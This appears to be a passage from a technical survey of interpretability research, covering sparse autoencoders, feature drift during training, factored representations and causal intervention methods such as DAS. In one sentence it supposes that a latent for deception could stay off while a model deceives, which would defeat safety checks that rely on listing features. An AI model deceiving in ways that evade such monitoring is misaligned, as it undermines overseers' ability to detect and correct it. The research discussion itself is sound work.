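If latents change with dictionary size, it is unclear which size gives the correct ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members can't be broken down further). They tested completeness and atomicity on eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma-2-2B.

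One test of completeness moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. In one comparison, 657 of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents (43%) had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the 768-latent SAE. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they contained information it had missed. One of them responded to "make sure", and its closest counterpart had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. Adding latents that had a close counterpart usually made reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE then contained the same information twice.

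Some latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain this with pictures that each show one of three shapes in one of three colours. Six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can represent any picture with two active. Nine latents can form an object code, with one latent for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active per picture. The sparsity objective favours the object code, even if the network being studied has separate directions for colour and shape.

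One test of whether SAE latents are atomic used a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, trained on the 49,152 latent directions of one GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

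The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. The best four out of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5%, so the latents clearly have parts in common. But almost half of the variance is unexplained, so these parts don't fully account for "Einstein". Absorption would predict the capital E, because a latent for one name can take in the direction for its first letter.

### The case for one correct set

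Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a single correct set of features may exist even though SAEs of different sizes disagree. They assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, with at most K active at once. If the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with a limit below K, and any exact dictionary with fewer directions must sometimes use at least 2K at once.

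"Varied enough" is a demanding condition because the relative strengths of active factors must vary, so that one combined direction can't cover every case. The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes doesn't contradict the theorem, because each colour and shape is either fully present or absent. A first letter is also either present or absent, and "short" always comes with its S, so the theorem may not apply to the factor that Chanin and colleagues studied. For factors that occur only together with a more general one, a separate result from Peng and colleagues guarantees that a large enough dictionary has latents that are active on the right inputs, but not that their directions are unique.

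Tests of the theory used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE, where a match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

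The theory also predicts that a general latent lost to splitting or absorption should return in a large enough dictionary. In the Gemini embedding model, a latent for texts that start with "a" followed this pattern. For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of texts on which the latent was active.

| Latents in the SAE | Latents active per input | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
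| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", each containing part of the direction for "a". At 131,072 latents, they no longer contained part of that direction. But the largest SAE could also use four times as many latents per input. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same limit, the dip disappeared, so the limit probably contributed more to the dip than the number of latents did.

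This could reconcile the theory with the results of Leask and colleagues. Their GPT-2 SAEs had an L0 between 35 and 44 at every size, although the largest had 128 times as many latents as the smallest. If that was too sparse, we would expect combined latents such as "Einstein". Running a meta-SAE on a large dictionary with a looser sparsity limit would test this directly. Peng and colleagues' evidence also comes only from embedding models, and their theory may not apply to the activations inside a model that generates text.

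### Same data, different random start

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose then paired the latents one-to-one to maximise average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7.

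Only 42% of latents were shared between runs. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were hard to describe, but some had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

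Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause of the disagreement between runs, because it increases when fewer latents are active, and these runs agreed more in that case. Longer training also increased agreement, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the training objective and regard an SAE as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model uses. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend presenting latents as one valid approximate decomposition and reporting how stable they are across seeds. Runs with a low share of matched latents may still have found related information, since they can agree on a subspace while dividing it differently, as in the tissue study.

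### Whether runs can be made to agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers should aim for agreement between runs and can achieve it. They measure agreement as the average absolute cosine similarity between the paired decoder directions of two runs. Well-chosen TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language model activations, and latents with similar directions tended to have similar descriptions.

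The average cosine similarity can be 0.80 even when a low share of latents match. If 42% of pairs were identical and the others had a similarity of 0.66, just under the cutoff, the average would be 0.80. But most of the unmatched latents in Paulo and Belrose's runs were much less similar than that, so differences in the models, dictionary sizes or training must also contribute to the gap.

Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem about exact sparse codes. If no two inputs with at most k active factors produce the same activations, a certain set of k × C(n, k)² examples determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. Here n is the number of latents and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. Their synthetic test used n = 16 and k = 3, which gives 940,800 examples. With only 50,000, TopK SAEs matched the true directions with an average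 cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for the standard design. For 32,768 latents with 32 active, the formula gives more than 10²⁰⁰ examples, so the theorem can't explain agreement on a real model, although it shows that agreement is possible in principle.

It is also unclear which SAE design is most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that standard ReLU SAEs agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity, which is the opposite of the synthetic result.

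More data helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5 to 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion. These are the shares of matched latents for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training activations | Standard ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
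| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million activations, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that another run would find the same latents. More data did not reliably reduce absorption.

The table may overstate how much separate runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs the paper describes, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a starting point. Paulo and Belrose had warned about this problem in another study, which compared Gemma Scope SAEs from neighbouring layers without knowing that they all used the same seed.

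Agreement between independent runs doesn't prove that their latents are correct either, because absorption lowers the training loss and every run could learn an S latent that doesn't activate on "short". In Song and colleagues' synthetic data, agreement between runs closely tracked agreement with the true directions. However, absorption happens when one factor implies another, and none did in that data because the program chose the active factors at random.

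### Neurons that change during training

The disagreements so far concern SAEs, but the roles of a model's own neurons also change during training. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the `for` loop and the function `len`, while OpenCoder-1.5B trained on two trillion tokens. For each element, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons (7,373) that responded to it most strongly and called them its carriers.

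For 16 elements, the grammar requires a later token, such as the colon that must follow `for x in y`. The model's error on these tokens stopped falling within the first 4% of training. Over the rest of training, the model depended increasingly on the current carriers. After 84 billion tokens, removing them increased the error by 0.25 nats more than removing a random set of the same size. At the end of training, the difference was 0.40 nats.

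The sets of neurons that carried each of the 169 elements were still changing at the last checkpoint. Only 14% of the carriers at the 84-billion-token mark were still carriers at the end, when removing the old set had no clearly greater effect than removing random neurons. Of the neurons that left a set, 57% came back, while only 17% of similar neurons that had not been in it joined, so each element seems to draw on a lasting pool of neurons. Measurement noise can explain only part of the change, because two sets of prompts at the same checkpoint gave carrier sets that overlapped by 84%.

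A linear probe identified the elements with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at each of the three checkpoints where Wilam tested it, so the information was still available. But accuracy alone doesn't show that the same direction carried it throughout. The drift slowed on a training branch where the learning rate was lowered, though the data mix changed at the same time, so the cause is uncertain. Finished models usually go through such a stage and may therefore be more stable. Even so, a neuron's label applies to one checkpoint and needs to be tested again after further training.

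### Smith's objection to the strong feature hypothesis

Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, questions whether each variable in a model has one meaning. Smith accepts that networks represent many features as directions. The strong hypothesis is that they represent all, or nearly all, of their features this way, and many researchers also assume that a person can understand each direction's meaning in isolation. Smith argues that neither claim follows from the successes so far.

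Smith gives the example of a loop counter, which tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. The count need not correspond to anything in the input or output. The texts that activate such a variable would reveal little about it, because its meaning comes from its use in the computation. That use may also vary. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that marked singular and plural nouns in one grammatical task but seemed to have narrower roles when judged by the texts that activated them most strongly.

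Smith also argues that a network can have knowledge that it does not represent explicitly. A chess program may choose a strong move by searching thousands of positions, without any variable that represents why the move is better. In such a case, a complete list of directions would omit part of the system's knowledge.

Absorption is weak evidence for the argument about use. Latent 1085 means "short" in most contexts and also signals "starts with S" in the spelling task, but this double meaning comes from how the SAE divides the model's activations. The probe finds the S direction in the activations for "short" as well as for other S words, so the model itself may have an ordinary variable for the letter. Disagreement between seeds is also weak evidence for Smith, because an SAE can fail to find directions that exist, as it often did in the synthetic tests. Drift shows that a neuron's role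 changes during training, which doesn't settle whether a variable has one meaning in a finished model.

In a comment under the essay, Smith adds that if the strong hypothesis is true, good SAEs should converge on a set of true features, and reports knowing of no evidence for this, even in toy models. There is now evidence from TopK SAEs, which recovered nearly all the directions in the simplest synthetic tests, and from Peng and colleagues, who found many persistent directions in real embedding models. But the synthetic data was built with true directions, and about 30% of the latents in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-latent SAEs did not persist. These results support the weaker claim, that many features are directions, more than the strong one.

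First letters are properties of the input that anyone can name, so they can't settle the loop-counter argument. Testing it requires a task in which the intermediate steps of the computation are known too. Smith's practical concern doesn't depend on the outcome of that test. Some researchers have proposed making a model safe by listing all its features and checking each one. But a latent for deception with gaps like those of latent 6510 could stay off while the model was being deceptive, even if the model represented deception with a single direction.

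## Transformers trained on five hidden processes

A word shows its own first letter, but when no single token reveals the source factors, it is harder to check what a network has learned. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on sequences from five hidden processes running in parallel. The trained networks represented the five processes separately, but each representation had two dimensions, so a single unit could not hold it.

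Three of the processes, called Mess3, each output one of three symbols at each step. The other two, called Bloch Walks, each output one of four. A program combines the five symbols into one of 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. Under one possible numbering, token 347 means the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3, while token 348 means 0, 2, 2, 0 and 3. The network receives only the token's number and learns to predict the next token.

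### The predictive vector

A Mess3 process has three hidden states. In the main experiment, it stays in its current state 70% of the time and moves to each of the other two 15% of the time. It then outputs the symbol that matches its new state 60% of the time and each of the other two symbols 20% of the time.

An observer with no information gives each state a probability of one third. After symbol 0, the probabilities of states 0, 1 and 2 become 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. A second 0 changes them to 0.73, 0.13 and 0.13, whereas a 1 would change them to 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. The three state probabilities form the predictive vector. It contains all the information that past symbols provide about future ones, so two histories with the same vector lead to the same predictions.

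In symbols, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be a table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that a process in state s moves to s′ and outputs x. If η₀ is the row of starting probabilities and **1** is a column of ones, the predictive vector after symbols x₁ to xₗ is

η = η₀ T⁽ˣ¹⁾ … T⁽ˣˡ⁾ / (η₀ T⁽ˣ¹⁾ … T⁽ˣˡ⁾ **1**).

The denominator is the probability of the whole sequence, and dividing by it makes the three numbers add up to 1. Only two of them can then vary freely, so every predictive vector is a point in a triangle. A Bloch Walk can't be described with a finite number of hidden states, but the same formula works with three numbers that aren't probabilities. One of them is always 1, and the other two give a point in a disc.

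### Ten dimensions or 242

A network could track the five processes with a joint code or a factored code. A joint code has one number for every combination of the processes' states. With three numbers per process, that makes 3⁵ = 243 numbers, and because their total is fixed, the code varies in 242 dimensions. A factored code keeps a separate predictive vector for each process. Each vector has three numbers with a fixed total, so the code varies in 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 dimensions.

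Two processes with two states each show how the codes are related. Let p and q be the probabilities that each process is in its first state. If the processes are independent, the joint code is

pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q),

which varies in three dimensions, while the factored code is just p and q. Adding the first two entries of the joint code gives p, and adding the first and third gives q. A linear regression can therefore recover both factors from either code, so a perfect fit doesn't show which one a network uses. Counting dimensions does.

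The factored code loses no information as long as the joint probabilities are products like these. Shai and colleagues show that they remain products if each token updates every process separately, T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾, where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one table by every entry of the next. If the states are correlated, the factored code loses information. For example, joint probabilities of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5 give p = q = 0.5, as do four probabilities of 0.25.

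### What the networks learned

The main model had four layers and a 120-unit residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output). Shai and colleagues applied PCA to the activations after the last layer and counted the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance. A factored code should need 10 dimensions, while a joint code should need 135 of its 242 because its variance is spread unevenly. The count was about 100 in an untrained network and 11 in the trained one.

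This network's 120 units were too few for the full joint code, so the larger models provide stronger evidence. A model with 480 units had more than enough room for it and still used the factored code. Results were similar with sequences of 33 and 101 tokens instead of eight.

Linear regressions from the activations recovered the triangles and discs of all five processes, with errors that fell throughout training. To find each factor's subspace, the researchers varied the symbols of one process while holding the other four fixed, subtracted the average activation, and applied PCA. The five subspaces had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they shared few directions. The Bloch Walks took up to four dimensions each, which would account for the total of 14 if each Mess3 process took two.

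Two lines only 10 degrees apart span two dimensions, just as perpendicular lines do, so equal totals don't establish that the subspaces are perpendicular, although the paper treats them as a sign of it. A separate test measured the angles directly, using an overlap score that is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. The overlap between the two main dimensions of each factor fell markedly during training for all ten pairs of factors. Two random planes in 120 dimensions would overlap by only about 0.02, so a low value isn't remarkable by itself. But the subspaces overlapped substantially in the untrained network, so training separated them.

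The separation begins in the embedding, the lookup table that turns each token into a vector before the first layer. After training, this table had about 12 substantial dimensions. Recording the hidden symbols separately requires 12, two for each three-symbol process and three for each four-symbol process.

The output layer may partly explain why the network represents the five processes separately. When the processes are independent, a token's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its five symbols. The output layer computes such scores as weighted sums, so it suits a representation in which the processes' contributions add up. The sources of ordinary text don't combine as simply.

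These tests also require knowing the hidden processes in advance. Varying one process requires control of the program that generates the data, and the regressions require the true predictive vectors. Neither is available for a model trained on ordinary text.

### Dependent and noisy factors

In another experiment, the processes formed a chain in which the symbol from one process determined how the next one behaved. The factors influence each other, but knowing the tokens is still enough to update each predictive vector separately, so factoring loses no information. The network's representation again settled at about 10 dimensions.

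Noise makes the factored code lossy. Shai and colleagues added noise by giving each token a probability ε of being replaced with a different random token. If a token contains a very unlikely symbol for one process, the token is probably noise, so its symbols for the other four processes should get less weight too. This makes beliefs about the processes correlated, and the factored code can't represent those correlations.

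For every ε from 0.001 to 0.5, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within hundreds of training steps and expanded only later. For ε up to 0.05, the final code was nearly the same as without noise. At 0.1 and above, it used more dimensions, although the spread of its variance still looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one. So the networks first learned a code that made their predictions worse than necessary, then partly corrected it.

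Shai and colleagues see this as a built-in preference for factoring. Alternatively, training may find the five separate predictions first because they reduce the loss fastest. Data in which the correlations between factors matter more than the factors themselves would help to separate these explanations. Recurrent networks, an older design that processes one token at a time, showed the same tendency, but more weakly. One with 32 units needed 10 dimensions, and one with 64 units needed 16.

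### A factor that needs a plane

A network can separate these factors perfectly and still fail a one-to-one test on units, because a unit outputs one number and specifying a point in a triangle or disc takes two. Two units per process would be enough to represent the point, but this wouldn't determine which two axes to use.

The three states of a Mess3 process are interchangeable, so its predictive vectors vary equally in every direction within the triangle. A unit that tracks the probability of state 0 exactly correlates at −0.5 with the probability of each other state. A unit on the perpendicular axis correlates at 0 with state 0, 0.87 with state 1 and −0.87 with state 2. Rotating both axes together by any angle gives an equally good description. This rotation changes the scores for single units even though it stays within one factor. In the autoencoders trained to disentangle image factors,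 by contrast, a rotation could blend size with brightness.

The planes also need not line up with the network's units. The residual stream has no activation function of its own to favour the units' axes, so a single unit's axis can lie partly in all five planes. That unit would correlate only weakly with any one factor, like the evenly mixed units discussed with the tissue images.

A fairer test would compare subspaces with whole factors by predicting each process's full predictive vector from each of the five planes. In a factored code, each plane would predict its own process well and the others hardly at all, regardless of how its axes are rotated.

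### Circles for days and months

Language models also have factors that need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no shift or rotation of the axes turns it into two independent parts or into parts that are never active together. A place's latitude and longitude could be reducible if they are independent. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate always narrows the other to at most two values.

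The researchers grouped SAE latents with similar directions and looked at what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group arranged the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months. If Monday is at angle 0, the horizontal coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, and −0.90 for both Thursday and Friday. A tilted axis would give each day a different value, but the values wouldn't be in calendar order.

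To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama answered 29 and 143. They then fitted a linear map from the activations to the point (cos 2πd/7, sin 2πd/7) for day d. They moved the activation to another day's point and replaced the part of the activation outside the circle's plane with its average value. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations, so the plane there contains nearly all the information about the starting day that the model uses.

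But the experiment doesn't show that the model adds days by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) report in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. When they copied the relevant activations from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model output the predicted sum (or that sum plus 100) more than 60% of the time. The model combined its inputs at layer 18, but a circle for the answer became readable only at layers 22 to 25. The model also stored the intermediate sum on circles, but with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 5 and 10.

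It is also doubtful that the arcs between days mean anything. Engels and colleagues had found that adding "very early" to a day shifted its point towards the previous day. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) confirmed the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving a point halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by about a minute at most, while an equally large change outside the plane changed it by one to two hours.

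In excerpts from the web, the preceding text mostly shifted all seven days together. Once Gupta and colleagues removed that common shift, the days formed seven separate clusters. This resembles the pentagon from the section on sparse autoencoders, where superposition packed five factors into two dimensions. If the days are represented the same way, the plane holds seven mutually exclusive factors rather than a single continuous factor, although their calendar order shows that the arrangement isn't arbitrary. Days of the week are discrete, so continuous concepts such as colour may behave differently. In the Mess3 triangle, by contrast, the points between the corners have a clear meaning because they represent uncertainty about the state.

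### What a sparse autoencoder does to a circle

Since latents are never negative, an SAE can rebuild any point on a circle with four of them (up, down, left and right), but using more can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose n evenly spaced latents rebuild a circle of radius 1 perfectly, with only the two nearest ones active for each point. Their average total activation is

(n/π) tan(π/n),

which is 1.27 for four latents, 1.05 for eight and 1.01 for 24. Each added latent covers a narrower arc and saves less. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on such a circle and found this kind of tiling. A manifold here is a curved line or surface along which a feature varies.

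They worry that an SAE might use its latents to tile common features instead of finding rare ones. In their model, the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls as i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is smaller than α, the number of features found grows more slowly than the number of latents. In a simulation with a single feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

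Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs have this problem. They use how often real latents are active to estimate that α is between 0.5 and 0.7. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, correspond to −(1 + α) in their formula. If latents are active about as often as the features they represent, that would make α negative and the problem unlikely.

Tiling also stopped when the distance from the centre varied, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because a latent covering a narrow arc needs a high threshold. With 24 latents, the threshold would be about 0.97. A point at radius 0.9 would then never activate the latent, while at radius 2 the latent would respond to points up to 61 degrees away. The day circle in GPT-2 varies in radius, so the harmless case, without tiling, may be more realistic.

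SAEs trained on real activations don't seem to settle on such a compact solution. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the number of latents needed to reconstruct concepts such as days, years and colours was well above each concept's dimension. For years, some latents responded to every year with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. A person who inspected these latents one at a time would see narrow, overlapping detectors and miss the curve they form together.

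Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why SAEs with different random seeds learn different latents, since many tilings fit the same curve equally well. For a circle, that isn't enough to explain the unmatched latents that Paulo and Belrose found. If two runs each tile the circle with the same number of evenly spaced latents, and at least four, the latents can be paired across runs so that none is more than 45 degrees from its partner. The cosine of 45 degrees is about 0.71, just above their cutoff of 0.7. The explanation could still work for features with more dimensions, or for runs that use different numbers of latents for a circle.

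One can also look for planes without using the true factors. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned from five processes of the same types, and grouped latents whose directions lay in a common subspace. Five groups each matched a different process, with an average R² of 0.61 (range 0.31 to 0.89). The grouping used no labels, but these figures come from the best of many settings, and choosing that setting probably required the true factors. One latent was active near a corner of all three triangles and at the centre of both discs, so even a latent in the best-matching group wasn't specific to one process.

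Levinson then searched Gemma-2-9B and found 13 groups of latents whose activations seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. Five of them passed at least one of two tests of whether position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single latent did. None of three random control groups passed either test. One of the five seemed to track grammatical person, and moving activations towards its corners changed the text as intended 42% of the time, but a control group reached 36%. Ordinary text also has no true predictive vectors to check the shapes against.

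## Testing by intervention whether a variable is localist or distributed

A probe or a correlation shows where a person can read a factor from a network's activations, but not whether the network uses the factor there. An interchange intervention tests this by running the network on one input, the base, while replacing part of the activation with its value on another input, the source. If that part carries one variable and nothing else, the output should change as if only that variable had changed.

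The researcher predicts the output by writing a small algorithm that might describe how the network solves its task, then making the same replacement in that algorithm. Interchange accuracy is the share of replacements for which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

### A network that computes AND after a rotation

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, explain the method with a network of two hidden units. Its inputs p and q are each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and the first layer rotates them by 20 degrees:

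h₁ = p cos 20° − q sin 20° and h₂ = p sin 20° + q cos 20°.

The output weights are 1 and 1 and the bias is −1.8, so the network answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. That happens only when both inputs are true:

| p, q | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | False |
| 0, 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | False |
| 1, 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

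The algorithm under test stores p in one variable and q in another, then computes p AND q. If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 1), replacing only the base's value for p with the source's makes the algorithm compute 1 AND 1, which is true.

If h₁ carried p and h₂ carried q, replacing h₁ would have the same effect. But when h₁ takes its source value of 0.60 and h₂ keeps its base value of 0.94, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. This corresponds to "false", which is the wrong answer.

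Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂.

In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's turns it into (1, 1), and rotating forward gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28. The network computes 0.60 + 1.28 − 1.8 = 0.08, so its output is "true", matching the algorithm's.

Replacing h₁ gives the right answer for 15 of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs, but the single failure is enough to refute an exact match between neurons and variables. The 94% accuracy is less impressive given that always answering "false" would score 75%.

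The result also depends on the output layer. With a bias of −1.4 instead of −1.8, the network would still compute AND, and all 16 replacements of h₁ would succeed, even though the code would be rotated by the same amount. An interchange test therefore measures the combined effect of the code and how much mixing later layers can handle without changing the output.

### Searching for the rotation

In a trained network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that Geiger and colleagues propose, finds one by gradient descent:

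1. Choose a layer, an algorithm, and the number of dimensions k for each variable.
2. Start with a random rotation of the layer's activations.
3. Make replacements in the rotated coordinates for many pairs of inputs, and compare the network's outputs with the algorithm's.
4. Adjust the rotation to reduce the disagreement, leaving the network's own weights fixed.

For one variable, the replacement is

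h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P projects onto the k-dimensional subspace that the search has assigned to the variable. Rotating the axes within that subspace leaves P unchanged. The test can therefore handle factors that fill a plane, such as the hidden processes of the last section, without anyone having to choose axes for the plane.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that replacing individual neurons is often the special case in which the rotation does nothing. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes DAS as replacing a "localist" search over sets of neurons with a search over distributed subspaces. The two searches can be compared directly by running both on the same layer. If groups of neurons do as well as subspaces, the variable is localist at the level of groups, and if only subspaces do well, it is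 distributed.

### Two equalities in one layer

Geiger and colleagues made this comparison on a task with four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is true if the objects match in both pairs, (w, x) and (y, z), or in neither. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. Each object is a random vector. After training, the three-layer ReLU network classified new vectors perfectly.

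They tested three algorithms. One computes both equalities and then compares them. Another computes only the left equality before the final step, and the last just stores the first object. All three give the right answers, so only an intervention can distinguish between them. These are the best scores at the first layer, where guessing gives about 0.50:

| Search | Both equalities | Left equality | First object |
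|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Brute force over groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Localist alignment nearest to the DAS solution | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The network computes both equalities, but these searches did not find separate groups of neurons for them. At the second layer the DAS score for both equalities was at most 0.67, and at the third it was close to chance.

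The localist scores are probably too low. The brute-force search tried only windows of adjacent neurons, so it could score lower than the nearest localist alignment, which rounds the learned rotation to whole neurons. There are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons out of 32, and an untested group might score above 0.73. The perfect DAS score came from a layer of 16 neurons with eight dimensions for each equality, so the two subspaces filled the whole layer. Using one dimension for each equality gave 0.88, which is better evidence for a compact distributed code than the perfect score. The reported scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotation.

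The task does not require a distributed solution. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) build a small network by hand for a version of the task in which the objects are numbers. One pair of units outputs max(0, w − x) and max(0, x − w), which are both zero exactly when w = x. Another pair does the same for y and z. Each equality therefore has its own two units, and both are needed because the first is also zero whenever w is less than x. The trained network could have learned such a code but apparently did not.

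### Whether a relation splits into its parts

A subspace that passes the test for "w equals x" might store w and x separately and leave the comparison to later layers. To check, Geiger and colleagues kept the learned rotation fixed and trained a second rotation inside that subspace, looking for a smaller subspace, half the size, that carried the identity of w. The scores were 0.50 to 0.51. They conclude that the network represents the relation rather than the objects it relates.

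The low score is weaker evidence than it looks because, as the last column of the table shows, DAS couldn't find the identity of w anywhere in the layer. No rotation in these searches let the researchers replace w, but w could still be present in a form that a rotation can't separate.

A language task gave the opposite result. Each example has a premise and a hypothesis that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The premise entails the hypothesis if the first word is a kind of the second, and negating both sentences reverses the relation. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model with 768 dimensions per layer, until it solved the task perfectly. They then looked for two binary variables, one for negation and one for whether the first word entails the second.

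At layer 9, DAS found both variables with an interchange accuracy of 1.00 using 256 dimensions for each, and 0.96 using 64. The nearest localist alignment scored 0.51. Within the subspace for entailment, a second rotation could replace the identity of a word with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. The researchers therefore interpreted the subspace as a data structure holding two words rather than a variable for the relation between them.

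The second test can establish only so much about the words, because the output has only two labels. Suppose the subspace encoded only how general each word is, with "car" more general than "taxi". Comparing the two words' generality would be enough to label every example in the task, and replacing one word's generality would change the label just as replacing its identity would. The results therefore support the split into two parts well, but give less support to the claim that each part identifies a word.

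### What a flexible search can find

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation to make the network follow the chosen algorithm. With enough freedom, the search might succeed whatever the network had learned, and a perfect score would then not show that the network had learned the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues tested whether distributed alignment search (DAS) can construct new behaviour from random structure by running it on untrained networks that performed at chance on the equality task. DAS could not raise interchange accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They took the results as a sign that DAS can't construct new behaviour this way, but the rise in accuracy in the larger networks suggests that it can to some extent. They report the control only for the equality task, so it doesn't cover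 BERT.

Sutter and colleagues took the objection to its limit in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They replace the rotation with any invertible function, which they call an alignment map, and prove that a suitable map then exists between any algorithm and any network. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activation in any layer.
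- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each variable in the algorithm a place.
- The network solves the task.

These are enough because each activation belongs to only one input. A sufficiently complicated map can in effect identify the base and the source from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and produce an activation that makes the network output it. The map then performs the computation that the test is meant to detect in the network.

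In experiments, gradient descent found maps of this kind. With rotations, accuracy on the equality task fell by the third layer, as in the original result. A non-linear map, implemented as an invertible neural network, was nearly perfect at every layer. Whether the variables seem to disappear in the later layers therefore depends on the choice of map. In untrained networks, the most complex maps reached more than 80% accuracy.

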